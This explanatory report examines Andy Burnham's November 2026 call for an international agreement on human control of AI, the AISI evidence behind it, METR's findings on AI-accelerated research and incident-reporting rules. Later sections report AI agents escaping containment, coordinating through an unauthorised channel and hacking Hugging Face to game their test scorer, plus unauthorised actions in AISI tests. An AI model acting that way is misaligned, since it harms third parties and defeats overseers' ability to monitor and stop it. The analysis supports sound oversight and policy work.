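# Andy Burnham's call for international agreement on human control of AI

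## What did Andy Burnham call for on 30 November 2026?

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister of the United Kingdom, called on other governments to agree that people must stay in control of artificial intelligence. He made the call twice that afternoon, in answers to a committee of MPs and in a written statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The statement's central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham also set out four "guardrails", which he wants the G20 to turn into an agreement, the Manchester Compact, while Britain leads the group in 2027.

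The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and its members include the world's largest economies. A different member leads it each year, and the United States is due to hand the presidency to Britain at a summit in Miami.

### The hearing

This was Burnham's first appearance before the House of Commons Liaison Committee, about four months after he took office. Its chair, the Labour MP Meg Hillier, has described it on her website as the committee of the chairs of all Commons select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinise government. Prime ministers have appeared before it regularly since 2002. The sessions range widely. The official transcript of this one, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), lists fifteen members present and 71 questions.

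Hillier first raised a cyberattack that had taken place three days earlier on the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham told her that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to the use of AI tools. He added that he had "something significant to say about AI" and asked whether to say it then or later.

The third question of the hearing gave Burnham the opening for his call. It came from Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had begun a long-term inquiry into AI in October. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its first witnesses were former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and the MPs then put that testimony to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.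 Byrne told the hearing that some companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop", and that this created "a new risk of loss of control". He asked how Burnham meant to defend the country against AI-enabled attacks and against AI systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe.

Burnham replied by reading out two passages from a letter he had received the day before from the government's AI researchers. He then gave his four principles.

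### What the terms mean

Those researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests and studies advanced AI models. The government set it up in 2023, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister, and Burnham credited Sunak with it at the hearing. The institute is not a regulator, and cannot order a company to withdraw a model or fine it for releasing one. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

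Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment, whereas older systems did one job. A model stops being frontier AI once better ones overtake it, so a rule for frontier AI applies to a changing set of products, which a small number of companies make. On the Saturday before the hearing, Burnham had spoken to the heads of two of these companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

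Byrne was worried about recursive self-improvement. Developers already use AI models to help build the next models, with people deciding what to try and whether to carry on. A model that could do all of that work by itself could build a more capable successor, which would be better at the same work and could build a still more capable one, with little or no human involvement at any step. Nobody knows how far this can go, and the passage Burnham read out calls it "highly uncertain".

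Burnham went further than the institute's letter, telling the committee that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, attributes those words to the letter. In the official transcript, they are Burnham's own comment, made after he had finished quoting the letter.

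Loss of control, the other half of Byrne's question, is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is easy to confuse with recursive self-improvement, and Burnham comes close to treating them as one thing when he describes "systems that could build themselves without human control" in his written statement. But a company could in principle let AI do all the work of building a new model and still be able to halt the process, and people could lose control of a system that has never improved itself. The two are linked by speed, because if each model builds the next in days, the people responsible have less time to find out what a new model does before it starts work on its successor.

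### The principle and the four guardrails

The statement gives the control principle as a rule for nations to "rally behind", and follows it with four guardrails on which Burnham wants "urgent international agreement". In short:

- Control: AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Transparency: developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
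- Independent verification: outside experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI as a force for good: the technology serves ends such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail restates the control principle in more practical terms. The second and third deal with how companies behave, and they matter to the first because a government cannot judge whether a developer is in control if it knows only what the developer chooses to tell it. The fourth addresses a different problem. A criminal who uses an obedient AI system to break into a hospital's computers has full control of it, so the control principle alone would not rule out the kind of attack that had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions.

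In *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, his account of the exchange, Byrne (2026) wrote that his committee's report on AI safety, published a fortnight earlier, contained many of the same principles as Burnham's list. Burnham attributed his principles to the AISI, conversations with other leaders, and talks with the AI companies. He said some people in the companies had become worried that development was accelerating without guardrails, a word he credited to President Trump.

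### What he announced and what he asked for

Burnham could take some of these steps himself. He announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and had the AISI's letter published that afternoon. He offered the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries that want help with the safety of frontier models, and offered companies its help with independent evaluation of their own frontier models. The institute is also to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit.

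The statement also discusses domestic cyber-security at length, including an investigation of the attack, a review of every department's defences and a promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the only legislation in the statement. The bill covers how essential services, data centres and IT providers protect themselves and report attacks, not how companies develop AI.

Everything else depends on whether nations and companies do what Burnham asked. He asked nations for an agreement, and he asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and to work with the AISI on the new standards. He attached no penalty to either request, and a company that turned down the institute's offer of an evaluation would break no rule he announced that day.

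Byrne raised this point directly. He told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would "roll with" the principles. Burnham answered that he was not offering "off-the-cuff comments". He said he had been talking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and had gathered from some people in the industry that "intervention is needed". His answer is evidence that parts of the industry want governments to act, but weaker evidence that any company will accept a particular check on its own work, which was closer to what Byrne had asked.

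### Two records of one afternoon

The transcript and the written statement differ in tone and, to some extent, in what Burnham was asking for. He told the MPs that the day was "the start of a new conversation about AI". He said Britain did not have "a monopoly on the wisdom here" or an approach that everyone must adopt, and was moving into a "convening role". He also said he did not want to alarm anybody, and spoke at length about health research and productivity. The quotation from Burnham in the written statement also begins with the good that AI can do, but it moves quickly to a "dangerous tipping point" and what nations "must urgently" do.

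Burnham told the committee, "We are drawing that line in the sand today", with "we" meaning Britain, whereas the written statement leaves it to nations to come together and draw the line. He also put the principle more loosely to the committee, saying that humans "have to remain in control of this technology". The written version, which uses "always" and "AI systems", is harder to satisfy because one system that escaped control would breach it, even if people remained in charge of the technology as a whole. His spoken remarks were more specific about verification. He told MPs that the independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", an idea he left out of the written guardrails.

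Burnham expressed alarm in person as well as in writing. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him telling the committee that "we're at the tipping point" at which AI could become a technology "that creates significant harm". The Straits Times reported that he also accepted that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 before acting. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged from Burnham's first four months in office that his timetable "could shift dramatically".

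The main difference is that Burnham's remarks to the committee called for a conversation, while the written statement called for an agreement. The two are broadly compatible, because a country that chairs a forum has to start discussions before it can ask others to sign anything. But an agreement demands more of other governments. A government that wants no new limits on its AI companies could join a conversation without giving anything up and say, based on the committee remarks, that it had done what Britain asked, which would be harder to say based on the written statement.

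### What he did not call for

In his written statement, Burnham did not call for a pause in AI development or a ban on any kind of AI system, and neither is among the four principles he gave the committee. He also did not propose in the statement that Britain pass its own law on frontier models.

Burnham had stronger proposals to consider. In September Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills in Britain and the United States to prohibit superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Perrigo traced the bills to a fear much like Burnham's own, that such systems would escape human control. The British bill came from Alex Sobel, a member of the Liaison Committee who was present on 30 November. A week after Perrigo's article, Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and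 peers had asked Burnham to back the ban, and that the government did not think it the right approach. But on 23 September Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Burnham told the committee that he had seen signs of "a change in our posture" on AI since September, when he first promised to put the subject at the top of the G20's agenda. The change did not extend to a ban. Burnham's approach would let developers build any system that is under human control, whereas Sobel's would ban a type of system outright.

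In a hard case the two might have the same effect. If nobody could show that a developer's model was controllable, a rule that humans must "always" retain control would seem to forbid running it, and perhaps finishing it. Burnham's four guardrails would let independent experts discover such a model, but they do not settle who would then have the authority to stop it.

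## What evidence lay behind the warning?

Burnham's main evidence was a four-page letter, dated 29 November, from the AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. He also drew on talks with the heads of AI companies and on a rise in cyberattacks. He presented the letter and the cyberattacks in one answer, but they raise different concerns. The letter is about whether AI could outpace the people who oversee it, while the cyberattacks show what people can do with AI that obeys them.

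### The letter

In the first passage Burnham read out, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. But they called it "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involvement.

The second passage gives their overall judgement. "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", they wrote, that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise it "on the current course", and that serious harm could follow. This forecast would no longer apply if companies or governments changed course, as Burnham was asking them to do.

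In a third claim, quoted by The Straits Times, De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that today's safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This sentence lacks the qualifier "highly uncertain" but hardly needs it, because the claim is only that evidence is lacking, which is weaker than evidence that the techniques will fail. How much this matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. A medicines regulator would refuse a drug on such a finding, because the maker must show that the drug is safe. Someone who thinks the burden falls on those who want restrictions would take the same sentence as a reason for more research.

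In December 2025, when the UK government announced AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, it said the institute's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the safeguards were improving. The time needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes on one generation of models to several hours on the next, roughly a 40-fold increase.

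The letter also contains measurements. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), the institute found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. At eight months per doubling, task length grows about 2.8 times in a year; at five months, it grows about 5.3 times. These figures are the firmest evidence known from the letter, but they measure hacking, not how well AI does AI research or whether people can control it.

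### Where Burnham was firmer

Burnham read the institute's hedges aloud to MPs, but his own comments were less careful. He introduced the second passage as "the conclusion they reach", although the passage called it a belief. He then added "That is where we find ourselves today", which presented a forecast as a description of the present. His comment that self-improvement had "come a lot closer" also went beyond the passages he read out.

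His written statement was even firmer. In the sentence Woollacott quotes, he said without qualification that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", a threshold past which a change reinforces itself and becomes hard to reverse. De Zoete and Burnikell had said it was highly uncertain whether AI development would ever reach one.

Burnham could have kept the letter's uncertainty and still made his case. A serious possibility that people are losing control of AI can justify acting now, because a government that waits for proof may get it too late to use it.

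### How AI could come to improve itself

AI companies improve their models by repeating a cycle. Researchers think of a change, perhaps to the training data or the model's design. They write code to try it, run a small experiment on costly chips, and keep the change if the results are good. Once they have enough good changes, they train a full-size model that includes them, test it and start again.

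AI can take over this work one piece at a time. A model might begin by writing some of the code, then run whole experiments and report on them. A later model might choose which ideas to try, and the one after that might decide when to begin the next full training run. From then on, each new model replaces its predecessor as the researcher, and if it is better at research, it finds the next improvements sooner.

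A closed loop can speed up or slow down, even with no human involved. The researcher gets better with each round, but the easy improvements run out and the remaining ones are harder to find. Rounds get shorter if the researcher's gains outweigh the added difficulty, but if the difficulty outweighs the gains, rounds get longer and progress fades.

Suppose, as an invented example and not a forecast, that a company takes 6 months to build one model, then 4, 2.7 and 1.8 months to build the next three. Outside evaluators check one model at a time and need 2 months for each, however capable it is.

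| Model | Months to build | Company finishes in month | Evaluators finish in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Third | 2.7 | 12.7 | 14.7 |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 14.5 | 16.7 |

The evaluators report on the first model two months before the company finishes the second, which leaves time to act on what they find. They report on the second about three weeks before the third is finished, and they are still checking the third when the company finishes the fourth. Checking now takes longer than building, and if the trend continues, the company will have built two more models by the time the evaluators finish with the fourth. Their reports now describe models that the company has already replaced, even though the evaluators are as good as ever and nobody has switched off or evaded the checks.

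The company could agree to wait for each report, but this would add a third to the time needed for the first model and more than double the time needed for the fourth. A company with competitors would find each wait harder to accept than the last. Jade Leung, the AISI's chief technology officer, had described a similar worry months before the letter. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), she said that "the relative speed of the technology" compared with institutions such as governments kept her up at night.

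The example depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that checking always takes two months. AI might help evaluators work faster, but more capable models may also be harder to evaluate. Nine days before the letter, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they grew. The other assumption is that each model takes about two-thirds as long to build as the one before. That cannot continue indefinitely, because the building times would add up to no more than 18 months, and the company cannot build an endless series of models in that time. The loop must slow eventually, but it may not do so before the evaluators fall behind.

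### How much AI speeds up AI research

The passages Burnham read out do not name the evidence that AI is accelerating development. The most detailed public study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), had appeared 24 days before the letter. METR is a California nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, and Byrne raised its redacted evidence at the hearing.

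According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

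METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

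Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the lowest would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. To explain the gap, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than those of its rivals. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows how far it applies to messier work, such as deciding which research idea is worth a month of effort. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits these limits.

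Faster progress is evidence of self-improvement only if AI is causing it. METR was confident that the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, on these estimates, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

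Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing what makes research faster could speed up everyone's work. But the redactions leave governments relying on METR's word about evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

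*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic said publicly and privately about its speed-up from AI. The company's public report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the measurements, and the public wording gave little sense of how close the company was to 2.

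The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model reaches the policy's category for dramatic acceleration when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the document it filed ahead of selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks it already has. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

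In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey on the use of AI revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown how badly people judge such things. The autumn study is better evidence because it relies mainly on how the models perform. It supports the letter's statement that AI is accelerating development, at least at one leading company. It does not show that AI can do the whole job, a question de Zoete and Burnikell had left open.

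### Will computing power or experiments slow the loop?

The best reason to expect a slowdown is that AI research needs more than ideas and code. Experiments need chips, and a company that suddenly gained ten thousand AI researchers would still have the same number of chips, so most of the new researchers would have to wait to run their experiments. Some ideas can be properly tested only at full scale, so small experiments cannot replace all the large ones. A large training run also takes weeks or months, whoever designed it. Getting more chips means building factories, data centres and power supplies, and AI cannot yet do much to speed up construction.

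The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest goes on at its old pace. The speed-up of the whole is then

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding is half the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job gets done only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI makes coding instantaneous, the job gets done only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, made an argument of this kind about Anthropic's figures for code output, and noted that some of his colleagues disagree. One commenter on his essay described the same thing in product development, where AI let a team test more ideas at lower cost, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

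One reply is that the share *p* can grow. A model that only writes code leaves half the work untouched, but a later model may also design the experiments and interpret the results. It could also get more out of the same chips by writing more efficient code and dropping poor experiments early. The other reply is that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. That finding covers one company and one year, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for anyone else to test. A bottleneck may also go unnoticed until the work that used to take longest has become fast.

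A limit on acceleration might not take effect soon enough to help the evaluators. In the invented example, the first model took six months and a check takes two, so the evaluators fall behind once the company works at more than three times its starting pace. If AI could speed up only half the work, the company would never exceed twice its starting pace, and the checks would always finish in time. If AI could speed up three-quarters of the work, the ceiling would be four times the starting pace, and the company would still outpace the evaluators despite a firm limit from computing power. The argument from bottlenecks is therefore strong against the idea of limitless acceleration but weaker against the letter's narrower claim that capabilities could advance faster than oversight.

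Some forecasters expect the limits to be a long way off. Lifland and colleagues now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Before METR's report, the group member with the shortest forecast had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Judging by the size of the revision, they gave a lot of weight to a single study with a wide range of possible answers.

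### Why METR thought the risk at Anthropic was low

A faster pace would matter less if developers had reliable ways to keep their models under control. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed little risk of catastrophe. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The three METR researchers called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but did neither.

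Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

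A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves, and the METR team that reported in November found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is the best independent support for the letter's claim that nobody has shown today's techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The evidence also gives some reason for calm about the present, because Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low and did not find that the models were trying to escape control.

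### What the laboratory leaders could add

Burnham held calls with Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the date on the institute's letter, and no record of either call is public. He told MPs only that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

Insiders have seen unreleased models and internal results that outside researchers may never see. Amodei had also said much the same in public. In September, as Brinsa recounts, he urged AI companies to slow down and said that models were doing a growing share of the work on their own successors. But he runs a company that is preparing to sell shares, and a product that is improving at record speed may well attract investors. His warning carries more weight where METR's measurements support it.

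The warning is also old. The Star reports that Rishi Sunak met Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI in Downing Street in 2023, and that he recalled them telling him AI's abilities were accelerating. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he said. The later measurements suggest they were right about the pace. All three of their companies have kept building more capable models since.

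### Are cyberattacks evidence of losing control?

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham linked to AI tools, forced some of the department's services offline. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham also told the committee that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, in November than in the previous six months combined.

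If that is right, the number of reports in November was more than six times the monthly average for the previous six months. But Burnham did not give the numbers, and 7 reports in November after 6 in the previous six months would fit his description as well as 700 after 600. He was also counting reports, and an organisation makes one only if it notices an attack, suspects that AI played a part and decides to tell the agency. Each of these is more likely when AI attacks are in the news, and November had brought a string of technology failures around the world. The figure is good evidence that organisations are seeing or suspecting many more such attacks, but it is not a reliable measure of how many more there are.

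Even a precise figure would not show that people are losing control of AI, because a criminal whose AI system obeys him is still in control of it. Ministers had drawn this distinction before. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the AISI, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, cited a warning that the risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious misuse. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question in March, Narayan (2026) explained that a model could behave in ways nobody intended or foresaw, and that many experts take seriously the possibility that people could then lose control of it.

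The attacks are indirectly relevant to that possibility, because the skills that let an AI system break into a network for a criminal would also help a system that nobody was directing. The institute's doubling times suggest that those skills are growing quickly. The attacks cannot show whether a system would use those skills without being told to.

The institute had better evidence on that point, from an accident in its own tests. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes how its researchers set AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, a cyber-security challenge and ran it 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The July incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face raised the same concern about agents getting past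 containment, and was the subject of questions to the government in a letter on the UK Parliament website.

For the test, the institute's researchers had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so it was not a full loss of control. But the agents had done something their operators did not want, and it had already begun when the operators noticed unusual data transfers. That is much closer to the danger described in the letter than a criminal's attack with software that followed his instructions.

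## What would human control and the four guardrails require?

Human control of AI requires three abilities, though Burnham spoke of it as a single thing. People need to be able to direct a system to do what they want, notice when it does something else, and stop it. They can have one of these abilities without the others. A company can switch off a model in its own data centre even if training failed to make the model behave as intended. An assistant that follows nearly every instruction but hides the few occasions when it cheats is easy to direct but hard to monitor. A researcher who sees criminals using a copy of a published model cannot turn that copy off.

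The control guardrail covers all three. The Prime Minister's Office version describes noticing and stopping as "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, had used a similar list in October, when she said AI must stay under "human direction, oversight and control", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

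### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out hacking tasks in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on those models got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to a research model that the company had never released.

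An outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They attacked mainly to find out how their test would be scored, so that they could trick the scorer, and were not trying to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were worried about, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents that saw what was happening declined to take part, and one reasoned that it was "clearly infrastructure hacking".

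In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw models in testing reach the open internet, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the tests did not need to stop. The main attack ran from 8 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been breached, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

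OpenAI first failed to direct the agents. Constantin reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so the company had partly taught them the behaviour it did not want. OpenAI also failed to notice what the agents were doing, because it did not run its monitors on these tests. The monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

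OpenAI was able to stop the agents throughout. It could have ended the tests in June, but it did not start ending them until 19 July. Before then, nobody with the authority to stop them understood that they should. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know of the agents' message channel or grasp its importance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI has since set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

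### Which humans, and what does "always" rule out?

"Humans" could mean the people who use a system, the company that makes it or the government of the country where it runs. Their wishes often conflict. When a model refuses to help a user break into a computer, the company, not the user, is in control. Burnham adds in his written statement that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which puts governments above companies in setting the general direction. He does not specify there who would give the order to stop a particular system. "Elected" also fits the G20 poorly, since its members include Saudi Arabia, which does not elect its government.

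The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of rules for developers, offers a more practical answer to part of this question. Under the Code, each company must say which of its people are responsible for the gravest risks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. A company that does this well has someone who can be reached at any hour and who knows whether they may halt a test. Assigning these responsibilities does not settle what happens when the company's choice differs from the government's.

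Burnham's phrase "step in" suggests that by "always" he meant only that people must be able to intervene at any moment, not that a person must approve everything an AI system does. The stricter requirement would put an end to AI agents, because people use them to avoid approving every step.

Even the looser reading is demanding, because it covers tests as well as products, and models that the public will never see. Short lapses also count, so OpenAI would have breached it in July even though the company regained control within days.

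It would also require people to act very quickly. Constantin reports that much of the damage at Hugging Face happened within 13 hours, and a future attack could be faster. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, which means another machine would stop the AI. This can still count as human control if people choose the conditions for shutdown, test the mechanism and can override it.

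### Does the principle forbid recursive self-improvement?

Burnham's written statement describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems building themselves "without human control". On that definition, the principle of human control automatically forbids it. But the AISI's letter defines it by the absence of human involvement, and people could still control a process they are not involved in.

The second reading fits better with the rest of what Burnham said, because he did not ask for a ban and his guardrail is about stepping in. On this reading, the principle allows self-improvement only under supervision. A company would need points at which people decide whether a new model may begin work on its successor, and those people would need enough time and evidence to say no. A manager who approved each model in five minutes, using a summary written by the previous model, would satisfy the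 wording without controlling anything. Burnham has not said how much the person in charge must understand, and an agreement that leaves this out could permit almost any form of self-improvement.

### Control at every level

Burnham told MPs that there must be "control at every level", a phrase that does not appear in the written guardrail. The levels might be the user, the company and the state, or the stages of a model's life, from training to release. For a developer, the guardrail would mean training models to stay within their instructions, monitoring them during testing and after release, and having a tested way to halt them.

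A company that ran hundreds of capable agents without using monitors it already owned would be in breach on any sensible reading. Smaller failures are harder to classify. A chatbot that gives a wrong date has not done what people want, but nobody would call that a loss of control. Monitors also miss things, and the guardrail does not specify an acceptable miss rate. An agreement would need a threshold, probably a stricter one for systems that could do more damage.

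In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of frontier models to build in a means of shutting them down, but the governor vetoed it. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, has no such requirement. That law concentrates on what developers must disclose.

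### Openness about risks and rapid incident reports

The spoken and written versions of this guardrail are almost the same. Developers should report incidents "rapidly" in one and be "quick" to report them in the other. Burnham did not specify a deadline, what counts as an incident, or who should receive the report. The European Union and California have already had to answer these questions.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice or in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator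 Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the limits as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. These deadlines apply to all frontier developers, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Large ones face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, a law firm.

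| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Later reports | Every 4 weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolution | Optional amendment |
| Who receives them | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| Other risk reports to government | Report on each model before its release | Large developers summarise risks from internal use, normally every 3 months |

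OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face incident one day after discovering it, well inside any of these limits. But it discovered this about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents reach the internet. A company can meet a deadline that runs from discovery even if it discovers an incident late, so the transparency guardrail depends heavily on how well companies monitor their models.

One remedy is to require companies to record smaller incidents before they grow. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents routinely and investigate the causes of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Under such a rule, the unauthorised internet access in May would have been logged, and someone might have asked about it before July.

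The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* puts the law's threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report the incident in California would have depended on the rule about deception.

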